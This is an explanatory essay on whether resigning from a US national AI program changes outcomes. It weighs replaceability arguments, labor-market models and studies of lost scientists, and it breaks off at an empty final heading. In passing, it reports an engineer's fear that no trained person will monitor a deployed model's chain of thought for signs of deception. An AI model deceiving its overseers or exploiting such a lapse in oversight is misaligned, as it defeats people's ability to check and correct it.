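# Replaceability and the counterfactual impact of leaving a national AI program

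## The claim that leaving is pointless

The counterfactual impact of leaving a national AI program is the difference between what happens if a person leaves and what would happen if they stayed. It depends heavily on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work in the same way. People who think about quitting a government AI project, or a company that builds AI for one, often hear that someone less scrupulous will take the job. If so, the person who resigns loses a salary and changes nothing, or makes matters worse.

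Sofia Liguori joined Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as a research engineer in 2023 and worked on using AI to route power through the electrical grid more efficiently. In April 2026 Google agreed to supply its AI for classified work at the Pentagon. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after the news, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. Her colleague Andreas Kirsch had resigned earlier that month, according to *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026). Whether such a departure changes anything depends mostly on whom Google hires next, how good that person is, what they would refuse to do, and who notices the resignation.

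### A national program inside private companies

A national AI program is a state's organized effort to develop or use advanced AI, including the private companies that supply it under contract. In the United States, those companies do much of the work. The Department of War (the Department of Defense, which President Trump renamed by executive order in 2025) has a central AI office, called the Super Intelligence Office since this autumn. But *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) explains that the office's flagship system, the Maven Smart System for command and intelligence analysis, is a Palantir product. The department's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, also runs on commercial models. It offered Google's Gemini first, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported the arrival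 of two competitors on 31 August.

The arrangement goes beyond buying finished software. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Biddle (2026) obtained the paperwork through a lawsuit and reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that all four contracts set up a two-way exchange of information between company and military. A January 2026 strategy memorandum signed by Secretary Pete Hegseth (Department of War, 2026) described military AI as a race and set out plans to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment in the industry. It also gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" terms to the department's AI contracts. These terms let the government use a model for any legal purpose, without further limits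 set by the supplier.

On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to put commercial AI on its classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Level 6, which handle secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems. But Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that only some of the companies already had contracts, while others were still working out the details, and that the department gave no start date or dollar amounts. Anthropic was not on the list. It had refused "any lawful use" terms, and the department had labelled it a "supply chain risk".

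Because the companies sell general-purpose models, an engineer can end up working for a national AI program without changing jobs. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a DeepMind researcher says that improvements they had worked on for other reasons might now help to harm people. Involvement is a matter of degree. Someone who adapts Gemini for a classified network is plainly part of the program, while someone who makes Gemini slightly better at everything contributes indirectly.

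The claim about replacement applies to companies as well as to people, and the government has worked to make companies replaceable. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said of the May agreements that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", according to Breaking Defense. Under the January memorandum, program managers are to build systems from interchangeable parts so that they can swap components at commercial speed. As Nolan observes, Google can therefore answer its critics by pointing out that other companies have accepted the terms too. Alex Turner, a research scientist, spent months trying to stop the deal and then left DeepMind. In Turner (2026), *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected the restrictions he drafted and that xAI would have handed over its AI regardless. He still thinks a refusal by Google might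 have emboldened the rest of the industry.

### Four premises

"Someone less scrupulous will take the job" runs several claims together. The word "successor" here covers whoever or whatever takes over the leaver's work, whether a person, a team, a company or an AI system. Set out in full, the reasoning has four premises:

1. Someone will fill the post.
2. The successor will do the work as well as the leaver did.
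3. The successor will be less scrupulous.
4. Leaving has no other effects.

People draw two different conclusions from this list. The no-difference argument holds that taking part is permissible, or leaving pointless, because the outcome is the same either way. It relies on a filled post, a successor of equal ability and an absence of other effects. It has no use for the premise about scruples, and conflicts with it unless scruples make no difference to how the job goes. The no-difference argument also undercuts a common reason for staying. If the outcome really is the same either way, an engineer who remains in order to restrain the program is achieving nothing by it. (Whether being replaceable would excuse a person's part in something wrong is a separate moral question.)

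The worse-successor argument makes the stronger claim that leaving does harm, because the next person will have fewer scruples. It assumes that the post will be filled and that the successor will be less scrupulous. It also assumes, though the list omits this, that the job gives its holder room to act on scruples by refusing a request, insisting on a test or warning a superior. The argument can still hold if the program loses some skill and the departure has some side effects, as long as the successor's conduct does more damage than the departure does good. Establishing that requires comparing the size of the two effects, not just showing that the successor is a worse person.

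None of the premises holds for everyone. While planning his campaign, Turner judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that losing a few hard-to-replace people would hurt the business because AI talent is so unevenly spread. This is one insider's estimate, but it shows how the claim that an employee can easily be replaced could be true of Liguori and false of the company's chief scientist. Posts also do not always fill quickly. In November 2026 an anonymous source told Vincent that the director of the Maven program was no longer in the job and that several senior roles in the Super Intelligence Office were vacant. The Pentagon would not say who was running Maven.

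A successor is less likely than it seems to be both equally able and less scrupulous. Where scrupulous people are scarce, an employer that loses one will probably end up with someone less careful, which supports the worse-successor argument. But the same scarcity makes the leaver's care a rare skill. In a job such as testing a model for dangerous behavior, doing the work well depends largely on care, so a less careful successor does it worse and is not equally able. If the employer held out for somebody just as careful, it would search for longer or settle for a weaker engineer, and the program would still lose work.

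A shortage of willing candidates also weakens the claim that leaving is pointless. Suppose an employer goes down a ranked list of candidates, and a share *q* of them, spread evenly over the list, would accept military work. On average, the employer must approach 1/*q* people to find a willing one. If 80 percent are willing, that is 1.25 people, and the program is barely affected. If only 20 percent are willing, it is five, and the successor comes from further down the list. The two premises are most compatible when technical skill is unrelated to moral objections and many able people have no such objections.

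### Measuring against what would have happened otherwise

*Counterfactual Impact*, by Christians for Impact, gives the example of a soup kitchen volunteer who helps feed dozens of people but was chosen arbitrarily over twenty other applicants. Had the volunteer never applied, one of the others would have served the same meals. The volunteer's work was useful, but its counterfactual impact may be zero.

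A replacement can match the original in quantity but differ in quality. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* considers a fundraiser who brings in £1,000 for a charity. Total giving stays at a roughly constant share of national income, so another charity would most likely have received the money eventually. The fundraiser does good only if their charity is more cost-effective than the other one, and does harm if it is less cost-effective. The worse-successor argument has the same structure, since someone fills the post either way and the effect of leaving depends on how the two occupants differ.

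This way of counting comes to the career debate largely from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. *Cooperative or competitive altruism* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, as writing that "what matters is not who does good but whether good is done". The method has a known weakness when several people act together. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* gives the example of a donor who gives $1 million but would not have done so if either of two organizations had been absent. The donor and both organizations can each claim the whole million, so their separate impacts add up to $3 million. With resignations, the method can instead undercount the impact. If a team of ten can spare any one member but cannot spare five, each of five leavers may correctly calculate an impact of zero, even though their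 leaving together stops the work.

### The terms of the calculation

The effect of leaving is a sum of four parts:

effect of leaving = −*vL* + *C* + *A* + *S*

- *L* is the amount of work the program loses, after allowing for what the successor does, and *v* is the value of one unit of that work. If the work is harmful, *v* is negative, and losing some of it counts as a gain.
- *C* is the change that results from the successor's different choices, such as dropping a safety test on which the leaver would have insisted.
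- *A* is the value of what the people who move do elsewhere. It takes in the leaver's next job and also whatever the successor gave up to come.
- *S* is the effect of the threat to leave and of the publicity afterwards, on managers, colleagues, lawmakers and the public.

All four parts are estimates of uncertain quantities. The no-difference argument is that every part is zero or that the parts happen to cancel. Putting *A* at zero is an especially strong claim, since it means the leaver will do nothing more valuable elsewhere. Turner thought he might do better AI safety work outside Google, which is a claim about *A*. The worse-successor argument is that *C* is negative and large enough to outweigh the rest.

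Suppose, for illustration, that a departure loses the program three months of skilled work and that each month of that work does 2 units of harm, so *v* is −2, *L* is 3 and −*vL* is +6. Suppose also that the successor's laxity does 4 units of harm, while the leaver's next job does 2 units of good and the publicity does 1. The total is +5, so leaving does good. If a successor of equal ability had started the next morning, *L* would be zero and the total would be −1, so leaving would do slight harm. The break-even point is half a month of lost work. Whether leaving does good can therefore depend on small facts about hiring, not only on the successor's character.

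With the same numbers, someone who thinks the work does 2 units of good a month counts the lost work as −6, for a total of −7, and leaving looks like a serious mistake. These two people agree about how fast the post will fill, how lax the successor will be, what the leaver will do next and how much the publicity is worth, and differ only on the sign of *v*. In practice they would disagree about other terms too, because one would see a protest that slows the program as a benefit and the other would see it as a further harm.

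People on both sides of the Pentagon contracts sincerely hold these opposite views. Liguori wrote to her colleagues that racing to deploy AI agents in present conditions would "definitely be a net evil". Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the US military. In an interview quoted by Turner, Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, argued that the company needs to work with governments because the world has become more dangerous and the success of democratic values can't be taken for granted. Hegseth goes further in the January memorandum and tells the department to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Anyone who believes that will think each month of lost work harms national security, and may see a scrupulous engineer who slows the work as part of the problem.

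The sign of *v* can also differ between two jobs in the same program, because it depends on the leaver's own work and not on the program as a whole. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours and Koehler, 2024) answers "it's complicated", partly because so much depends on the role. Turner, for example, fears that when Google's model runs on a classified network under the contract, nobody with the right training will read its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out, for signs of deception. Even someone who thought Google should never have signed would see value in an engineer building that kind of monitoring, and would have to count the loss of that work as a drawback if the engineer quit.

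## How a vacated post is filled

The amount of work a program loses when someone quits, *L* in the calculation above, depends on how employers replace people. Effective altruists studied this in the early 2010s, mostly to decide whether to take a job, not whether to leave one. They first concluded that one person usually makes very little difference. They later qualified that conclusion heavily, and most of their reasons for doing so apply to resignations too.

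### The replaceability doctrine

*Just what is making a difference*, an early post by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, argued that competition for "ethical" jobs is so stiff that the next candidate would be almost as good, so most people who take one make a difference of "almost zero". 80,000 Hours now marks the post as out of date. Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Replaceability* (jefftk, 2012) applied the same reasoning to leaving. In his example, a surgeon who could expect to perform 4,000 life-saving operations by age 70 tires of the job and retires at 47. Her colleagues work somewhat more while the hospital hires a replacement, and other surgeons save the 2,000 people she would have saved.

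MacAskill (2013) brought the claim into academic philosophy in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. In his example, Sophie would save ten lives a week working for a charity. Because such jobs are competitive, a slightly less efficient person would take her place and save nine, so Sophie's contribution is one life a week. He made the same causal claim about harmful work. If Sophie turned down an engineering job at a petrochemical company, someone else would take it, and carbon emissions would probably be no lower. MacAskill used this claim in a moral defence of such careers. But the figure of nine lives is illustrative, and he concedes in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex in practice.

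Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, revised the doctrine in its July 2015 article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. He still accepted that a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations makes less difference than saving 100 lives. But that doesn't imply the true number is close to zero, and a large harm can be halved and still be large. The employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. Its top candidate may also be much better than the next one, since organizations often say that hiring is very hard. Todd apologized for having sometimes presented a "misleadingly simple view" and for having used it as a partial defence of harmful jobs. He suggested, among other things, asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you.

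Someone who quits is usually harder to replace than someone who turns down an offer. An employer can go back to the other applicants when a candidate declines, but when an engineer leaves after three years, it has to search again and loses what the engineer learned on the job. In 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan explains that one more or one fewer applicant to medical school has no overall effect on the number of British doctors, because the schools have a fixed number of places and more than enough qualified candidates. A qualified doctor who gives up medicine does reduce the number. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan estimates the loss at about half a doctor for each one who leaves, and considers an earlier estimate of 0.6 reasonable.

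### One worker fewer

These fractions come from the standard model of supply and demand. Suppose that *E* people of equal skill work for many employers, and that pay settles at the level where the number of people willing to work equals the number that employers want. When pay rises by 1 percent, the number of willing workers rises by *e_s* percent, the elasticity of supply. The number that employers want falls by *e_d* percent, the elasticity of demand (written here as a positive number). If one worker withdraws, the result follows in five steps:

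1. At the old rate of pay, employers still want *E* people, but only *E* − 1 are available.
2. Employers compete for them, and pay rises by a small proportion *g*.
3. Higher pay attracts *e_s* × *gE* other people, so supply becomes *E* − 1 + *e_s* × *gE*.
4. Higher pay also makes employers want *e_d* × *gE* fewer people, so demand becomes *E* − *e_d* × *gE*.
5. Pay stops rising when supply equals demand, which happens when *gE* = 1/(*e_s* + *e_d*).

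Employment has then fallen by *e_d* × *gE*, so:

share of a post lost = *e_d* / (*e_s* + *e_d*)

Other people fill the remaining share, *e_s*/(*e_s* + *e_d*).

In a market of 1,000 scarce specialists, with *e_s* = 0.5 and *e_d* = 1, one departure raises pay by 1/1,500, or about 0.07 percent. That attracts a third of a worker from elsewhere, and employers give up the other two thirds of the post. In a market of the same size with a large pool of candidates and employers whose headcount is nearly fixed, so that *e_s* = 4 and *e_d* = 0.5, pay rises by only 0.02 percent. Other people fill eight ninths of the post, and one ninth is lost. If the leaver would otherwise have stayed for three years, the loss is two years of work in the first market and four months in the second.

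| Labor market | *e_s* | *e_d* | Share of a post lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce specialists | 0.5 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Scarce specialists, employers who will pay almost anything | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1/6 |
| Deep pool, nearly fixed headcount | 4 | 0.5 | 1/9 |
| Fixed number of posts, with a queue of candidates | any | 0 | 0 |
| Employers who hire everyone good enough | any | infinite | 1 |

The fraction of a post lost per departure is an average over many cases. Most employers would not react to a 0.07 percent rise in pay, but occasionally one more departure will lead an employer to cut a position. The intuition, as 80,000 Hours puts it, is that if 1,000 workers together affect a market, each has on average a thousandth of that effect.

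The table also shows that scarcity alone does not make the loss large. Employers who will pay almost anything keep most of their headcount even when specialists are scarce, because they hire people away from other work. 80,000 Hours suspects that demand is fairly inelastic in knowledge-based industries, where employers can't easily replace people with machines or materials. A government that believes it is in a race, as the War Department does, has a further reason to offer high pay.

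Evidence on supply is better, though it comes from other occupations. *The Impact of Labour Demand Shocks When Occupational Labour Supplies Are Heterogeneous* (Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique, 2025) studied men in full-time work in West Germany between 1985 and 2010. It split 120 occupations into a flexible and a rigid group by how readily workers had moved between occupations in earlier years. A 1 percent rise in pay went with about 3.7 percent more employment in the flexible group and about 1.7 percent more in the rigid group. Occupations with more graduates, more analytical tasks and stricter licensing tended to be more rigid, and doctors and pharmacists were the most rigid.

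With *e_d* = 1, the figure for the rigid group implies a loss of 37 percent of a post, well short of two thirds. But that figure describes adjustment over 25 years, and supply responds slowly where training is long. After hiring and starting salaries rose sharply in the US oil industry, universities quadrupled their output of petroleum engineers between 2003 and 2013, according to *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, also found that enrolment in engineering is highly sensitive to career prospects. Kuehn and Salzman explain that until new engineers are trained, firms struggle to find substitutes and pay can jump. A program that loses a specialist is therefore likely to lose most of that person's work early on, before higher pay can attract newcomers.

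The result also depends on how broadly one defines the market. A single company can hire from its competitors, so it faces a much more elastic supply of labor than the field as a whole. When an engineer quits, Google might lose almost no labor, while the Pentagon's suppliers as a group lose a substantial part of one engineer's work.

### Fixed posts and hiring thresholds

Some employers have a fixed number of posts, regardless of pay. If qualified people are waiting to fill them, as with training places for British barristers, a departure doesn't reduce headcount. But sometimes nobody qualified is waiting, and the vacant senior roles in the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office suggest that this happens in national AI programs. If an office can't raise its pay enough to attract everyone it wants, each departure reduces its headcount by one.

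Other employers hire everyone who meets a standard, a practice called threshold hiring. Kuhn's example in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* is the trading firm Jane Street, which he describes as expanding as fast as it could find people able to do the work. Someone who joins such a firm takes nobody else's place. By the same reasoning, someone who leaves has no successor waiting, because everyone available who meets the standard already works there. 80,000 Hours accepts that highly specialized employers may hire this way, but expects it to be rare for entry-level jobs.

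Paul Christiano, who had published his own analysis of replaceability in 2013, objected in the comments on Kuhn's post that firms do not choose their hiring thresholds at random. A firm wants to hire anyone who will make it money, and how much the next person makes it depends on how crowded the sector is. When people leave the sector, firms gradually lower their thresholds. Christiano therefore expected the long-run loss to be much closer to the supply-and-demand figure than to a whole post. Todd, commenting on the same post, gave a rough range of 0.2 to 0.8 of a job for each person who joins an ordinary labor market.

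The two views are compatible if they describe different periods. An AI company that hires every outstanding researcher it can find will be one researcher short for some time after a resignation. If it later lowers its hiring standard to fill the post, the replacement will be less able.

### Delays, know-how and clearances

The formula counts equally skilled workers and compares the market before and after it has adjusted. It leaves out differences in quality between the leaver and the successor, and the time it takes to hire and train someone. It also leaves out tacit knowledge, the know-how that people never write down, such as which experiments failed and why. (Later sections take up what happened when organizations suddenly lost people who had such knowledge.)

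Suppose an engineer who would have stayed another 24 months leaves a post that the employer is certain to refill. The post stands empty for three months. The successor then works at half speed for four months while learning the job, and at 90 percent of the leaver's level for the remaining 17. The employer loses 3 + 2 + 1.7 = 6.7 months of work, although the formula for a fixed post gives a loss of zero. These numbers are invented, but even a much smaller loss would exceed the half-month break-even point in the earlier example.

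Colleagues can reduce the loss by working longer hours, as Kaufman's surgeons did. If they did half the work of the three months the post is empty, the total loss would fall to 5.2 months. But if they cover the post by neglecting other tasks for the same program, the program loses that work instead.

National programs also restrict who may apply. A job on a classified network may require a security clearance (the government's permission to handle secret information) and perhaps citizenship. Such rules lower the elasticity of supply, much as licensing seems to in the German data, because higher pay cannot attract ineligible people. They also delay hiring if the best candidate has to wait for a clearance. An employer in a hurry may prefer someone who already has one, and that person is quite likely to be working on another classified project.

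### The chain of moves

Employers replace most people who quit. *Jobs and Matches* (Schoefer and Mercan, 2019) analysed surveys in which German employers described the last opening they had filled. In 56 percent of cases, the employer was replacing someone who had left or was temporarily away, for example on maternity leave. At West German workplaces with at least 50 employees, each additional quit was associated with 0.74 to 1.0 additional hires within the year.

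Schoefer and Mercan's result is consistent with the idea that a departure could eliminate two thirds of a post, because they were counting hires at the workplace that lost someone. If the new hire came from another employer, that employer now has a vacancy. Economists call the resulting series of moves a vacancy chain. The Philadelphia Fed's *The Propagation of Vacancy Chains and Their Impact on Labor Market Dynamics* summarizes research which found that replacement accounted for 45 percent of hiring in a large sample of US workplaces. A chain ends when someone who was out of work takes the vacant job, or when the new hire comes from a shrinking firm that does not refill their old job. A company can therefore replace everyone who leaves while the field as a whole shrinks.

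When someone leaves a national program, the program returns to its previous number of workers only if the chain of replacements brings in someone from outside it. If Google fills a classified post with someone from an advertising team, the program is back to full strength and the advertising team is one short. If Google instead hires someone with a clearance from another Pentagon supplier, the vacancy moves to a different part of the same program, which can still be a worker short even if Google fills its own post within a week.

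The chain also determines *A*, the value of what people do elsewhere. If everyone in the chain is equally good at each of the jobs, the posts in the middle are occupied whether or not the leaver quits, so the only posts that make a difference are the one the leaver newly fills and the one that ends up empty.

Suppose an engineer leaves a classified project for an AI safety group that had been unable to fill a post worth 10 units of good a year. A programmer from a medical software company takes over the engineer's job, a university lecturer takes over the programmer's, and the university leaves the lectureship vacant, which loses 3 units a year. The programmer does the engineer's job equally well, so *L* is zero. But leaving does good, because *A* is 10 − 3 = +7 units a year.

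The result would be different if the safety group had another equally good applicant. The engineer would then displace that applicant, who would go elsewhere and start a second chain. 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect*, an early post about banking, mentioned both chains but set them aside because competition for banking jobs makes the effects "pretty small". But stiff competition shows only that neighbouring candidates have similar abilities. The job left empty at the far end of the chain could still be valuable, and so could the leaver's new job.

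*A* can also be negative. 80,000 Hours now advises that taking a job can be worthwhile even if you are no better at it than your replacement, because it frees them to do something else. Leaving can draw the replacement away from valuable work. If the engineer had retired and the successor had come from the AI safety group, the group would have lost a researcher and *A* would have been −10.

Nobody can trace a real chain very far. Kuhn concludes that because hiring is opaque, a clean, general estimate of what would have happened otherwise is nearly impossible. Christiano answered that not knowing the details is no reason to assume that one fewer person means one fewer job, and that supply and demand should remain the default estimate. This seems right for the number of workers a field loses, but it helps less with *A*, which depends on the specific jobs people leave and take.

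### Leaving the field or joining a rival

The formula applies to someone who leaves a labor market, but many people who resign only change employers. An engineer who moves from Google to OpenAI, which has also agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, is still available to the national program. Google has to replace the engineer, but OpenAI has gained a worker, so the program loses little beyond the time both companies spend on hiring and training.

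An engineer who moves to Anthropic, which refused the Pentagon's terms, leaves the pool of people working for the Pentagon's suppliers. But Anthropic might otherwise have hired someone else, who may now go to Google. If three in ten of the candidates displaced this way end up at a Pentagon supplier, the supply of workers to the program falls by 0.7 of a person on average. In the market for scarce specialists described above, the program then loses 0.47 of a post instead of 0.67. If Anthropic hires everyone who meets its standard, the engineer displaces nobody and the full 0.67 applies.

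How much an engineer achieves by leaving a national AI program for Anthropic depends on what they object to. If they oppose military uses of AI, the move reduces the staff on that work by roughly half a post or more. If they think AI is advancing too fast everywhere, it achieves much less, because Anthropic also builds frontier models and the field has as many engineers as before. The engineer would have to stop building AI altogether to reduce that number, and even then higher pay would attract other people, who would make up part of the loss.

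## What happened when scientists and specialists were suddenly lost

The supply-and-demand formula treats workers as interchangeable. Economists have also measured the effect of losing a particular person, mostly by studying sudden deaths and the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists from German universities. Close collaborators produced less for years afterwards, while other colleagues in the same organization mostly carried on as before. In some research fields, newcomers made up for the collaborators' lost output within five years.

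### Why deaths and dismissals are informative

Ordinary departures are poor evidence of how much a loss matters because people choose when to leave. An engineer may quit because a project is failing, and the departure then looks more harmful than it was, since output would have fallen anyway. Another may leave only after finishing the project and training a successor, which makes the departure seem to do little harm. Employers also influence who leaves, since they try hardest to keep the people they cannot replace.

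A sudden death usually has nothing to do with how the work was going. Researchers can therefore compare the people or firms it affected with similar ones that lost nobody:

effect of the loss = change in the affected group − change in the comparison group

Suppose a dead scientist's coauthors go from 10 papers a year to 8, while similar scientists who lost no coauthor go from 10 to 9. The estimated effect of the death is a loss of one paper a year, because the comparison group also fell by one. Economists call this method difference in differences. It assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had died. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the groups followed similar paths in the years before the death.

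*Peer Effects in Science* (2012), by the economist Fabian Waldinger, uses data on all scientists at German universities from 1925 to 1938. In 1933 a law dismissed public employees who were "non-Aryan", which included anyone with a single Jewish grandparent, or whom the regime considered politically unreliable. Onozuka (2012), in a Japanese-language summary of the paper, reports that 13 to 18 percent of university researchers lost their posts in 1933 and 1934. Some departments lost more than half of their scholars and others lost nobody, for reasons unrelated to how well the departments' research was going. But the dismissed researchers had stronger records than average, and several had won Nobel Prizes, so the results describe the loss of unusually good scientists.

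None of these people left in protest, and colleagues and the public learned nothing from their absence about whether the work was dangerous or wrong. The studies are therefore evidence about *L*, the work a program loses, but not about *S*, the effect of threats and publicity. They also measure papers, patents and pay, which can't show whether a successor had fewer scruples.

### The collaborators left behind

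*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists in the United States who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at age 67 or younger. It compared 5,267 of their coauthors, all of whom held posts at medical schools, with similar coauthors of eminent scientists who had not died. The output of the dead scientists' coauthors fell by about 8 percent, counting papers in frequently cited journals more heavily to allow for quality. It fell by about 5 percent even excluding papers written with the dead scientist.

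The decline became statistically clear only after three or four years, and the coauthors did not recover. Azoulay and colleagues suggest the delay arose because it took time to use up the star's last ideas and because a typical grant lasted three to five years. Interrupted projects cannot explain most of the loss, because on average nine years had passed since the last joint paper. Coauthors at the star's institution did no worse than those elsewhere, but those who worked on topics most similar to the star's did considerably worse. The stars' connections to funding bodies made no detectable difference. The researchers conclude that the coauthors had mainly lost a source of ideas.

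These stars were in roughly the top 5 percent of their profession, and the researchers would not expect the death of a "humdrum" coauthor to have a similar effect. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) studied more typical technical workers by linking American patent records to tax records. They matched each of 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents. They then compared 14,150 co-inventors of those who died with 13,350 co-inventors of the living matches.

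Eight years after the death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4 percent less than they otherwise would have, or about $7,000 a year. Their patent output, weighted by later citations, was 15 percent lower. Over the whole period after the death, their patent count was about 9 percent lower, but only about 3 percent lower excluding patents shared with the dead inventor, so most of the loss was joint work that never happened. The loss was greater for pairs who had worked together for longer, more recently and on a larger share of the survivor's patents. Jaravel and colleagues attribute this to skill in working with a particular person, built up over several projects. A new partner of equal ability would start without that skill.

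The dismissals in Germany had effects of a similar size. According to Jaravel and colleagues, Waldinger found that losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a researcher's publications by 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry.

Among the inventors, the harm depended on rank. Survivors lost a significant amount when the dead co-inventor had been in the same earnings group, and tended to lose more when the co-inventor had earned more than they did. They had no significant loss when the co-inventor had earned less. If AI teams work the same way, a senior researcher's resignation will also reduce the output of junior colleagues, but when a junior engineer resigns, the program will lose mostly that engineer's own work.

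The inventors' losses also built up gradually, because patents from earlier collaborations kept bringing in income. A manager who checked after a year would have underestimated the damage. The decline was much less gradual in technologies where inventions take less time. AI developers release new models within months, so a team that loses a leading researcher would probably notice sooner than a medical school did.

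### Firms and university departments

Coworkers who had not collaborated with the lost person fared better than collaborators. Jaravel and colleagues tracked 13,828 inventors who had been at the same company as someone who died but had never shared a patent with that person. They became slightly more likely to have a job and produced slightly more patents, perhaps because the death opened up promotions and freed resources. Waldinger found that professors who stayed in Germany did not become less productive when their department lost colleagues, even very distinguished ones.

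Replacing a worker who is suddenly lost can be expensive for the employer. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) uses German social security records to study about 34,000 small firms in which a full-time worker under 65 died unexpectedly. It excludes workers who had been in hospital or had a long sickness absence in the five years before their death. The paper tests whether the surviving coworkers' pay rose, because a firm that could immediately hire an equally good replacement at the going wage would have no reason to pay its other workers more.

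Coworkers' earnings rose by about 0.6 percent in the year after a worker's death. Over five years, the firm's existing staff together earned an extra €4,241, or about 13 percent of the dead worker's annual pay. They also became more likely to stay at the firm. If shock or extra stress had led them to demand higher pay, more of them should also have left. Jäger and colleagues therefore conclude that the firms were paying to keep people who had become harder to do without.

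The raises went mainly to people in the same occupation as the dead worker. They were larger where the local labor market had few such workers, as it does for employers of rare specialists. When a manager or a highly skilled or specialized worker died, the pay of people in other occupations fell. One would expect this if their work was worth less without the specialist, as a laboratory technician's might be if the only chemist died.

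From these pay changes, the researchers estimated that replacing a worker costs between 65 and 278 percent of annual salary, or about 8 to 33 months' pay. Surveys of employers usually find hiring and training costs of around one month's pay. The higher estimates depend on an economic model, and part of the raises may have paid for longer hours. A version of the model that allows for this still gives a cost of 65 percent. The firms had only 3 to 30 full-time employees, so unlike Google, they had little chance of moving somebody from another team.

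Replacement cost also differs from lost work. A firm might spend a year's salary on recruitment and raises but lose only a few weeks of output. A 2013 paper by Isen, which Jäger and colleagues cite, provides more direct evidence of lost output. After a worker's death, firms' revenue fell by more than they saved in labor costs.

Comparing the loss of people with the loss of equipment makes it easier to judge whether an organization can recover by spending money. Wars usually cause both losses at once. Ganguli and Waldinger found in *War and Science in Ukraine* that Ukrainian scientists published about 10 percent fewer papers after Russia's invasion, but Ukraine had lost researchers, buildings and foreign partners at the same time. In Germany the two losses came years apart. The government began dismissing scientists in 1933, and Allied bombing destroyed university facilities during the Second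 World War. The departments hurt most by the dismissals were not necessarily those hurt most by the bombing.

*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) separates the effect of losing scientists from the effect of losing facilities to bombing. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10 percent of its facilities reduced it by 0.05. The loss of star scientists did the most damage. The effect of the bombing eventually disappeared, but departments that had lost scientists remained weaker for decades.

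Although the remaining professors published as much as before, a department's total output stays lower if the people it lost are replaced by less productive ones. This is a particular risk after the loss of stars, who help attract other good scientists. Losing scientists also harms training. An earlier version of *Peer Effects in Science* found that the quality of the local faculty mattered a great deal to doctoral students, though not to professors. According to a summary by Clarivate, a company that sells research data, students' job prospects and their chances of publishing a dissertation in a top journal declined after the dismissals.

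The German universities were also recruiting from a depleted national pool. Most of the dismissed scientists soon emigrated, and the regime barred people like them from public posts, so a department that hired from another German university weakened that university. This made replacing the dismissed scientists much harder than replacing one engineer who leaves a company for a rival.

### Fields that newcomers entered

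A field can recover even if the collaborators of a lost scientist do not. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists between 1975 and 2003. About half died after a long illness and 41 percent died suddenly, and the main results held for both groups. The researchers used software to group papers by topic, rather than by author or citation, and identified 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had been active. They compared these with 31,142 subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

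After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, and everyone else published 8.6 percent more. The increase amounted to more papers than the decrease because collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the total. In a subfield with 100 papers a year, collaborators' output would fall from 11 papers to about 9 and everyone else's would rise from 89 to about 97, a net gain of around 5. The estimate of the net gain is too imprecise to rule out zero, but five years after the death, the additional papers from non-collaborators fully offset the collaborators' decline.

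These totals leave out the star's own papers, both before and after the death, so they show that the rest of the field made up for its own losses, but not that it also replaced everything the star would have written. The newcomers had mostly been working on other topics. Their total output did not rise, because they wrote more in the star's subfield and less elsewhere.

The newcomers did good work. The number of papers by non-collaborators in the top 1 percent by citations rose by about 38 percent. The newcomers addressed central questions in the subfield but drew on more recent ideas from outside it, and most of the growth came from papers that did not cite the star. If replaceability means that others would do the same work in the same way, these stars were only partly replaceable, even in subfields where the number of papers fully recovered.

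Outsiders had more likely stayed away because they did not want to compete with such a dominant figure than because the stars used their power to keep rivals out. Of the 452 stars that Azoulay and colleagues studied, only three had recently sat on the panels that award federal medical research grants, and only three had edited journals. Newcomers seemed to enter less readily where researchers shared a narrow set of methods, often worked together, or had received much of the available funding through the star's circle. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but they all pointed in the same direction.

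### Applying the results to a national AI program

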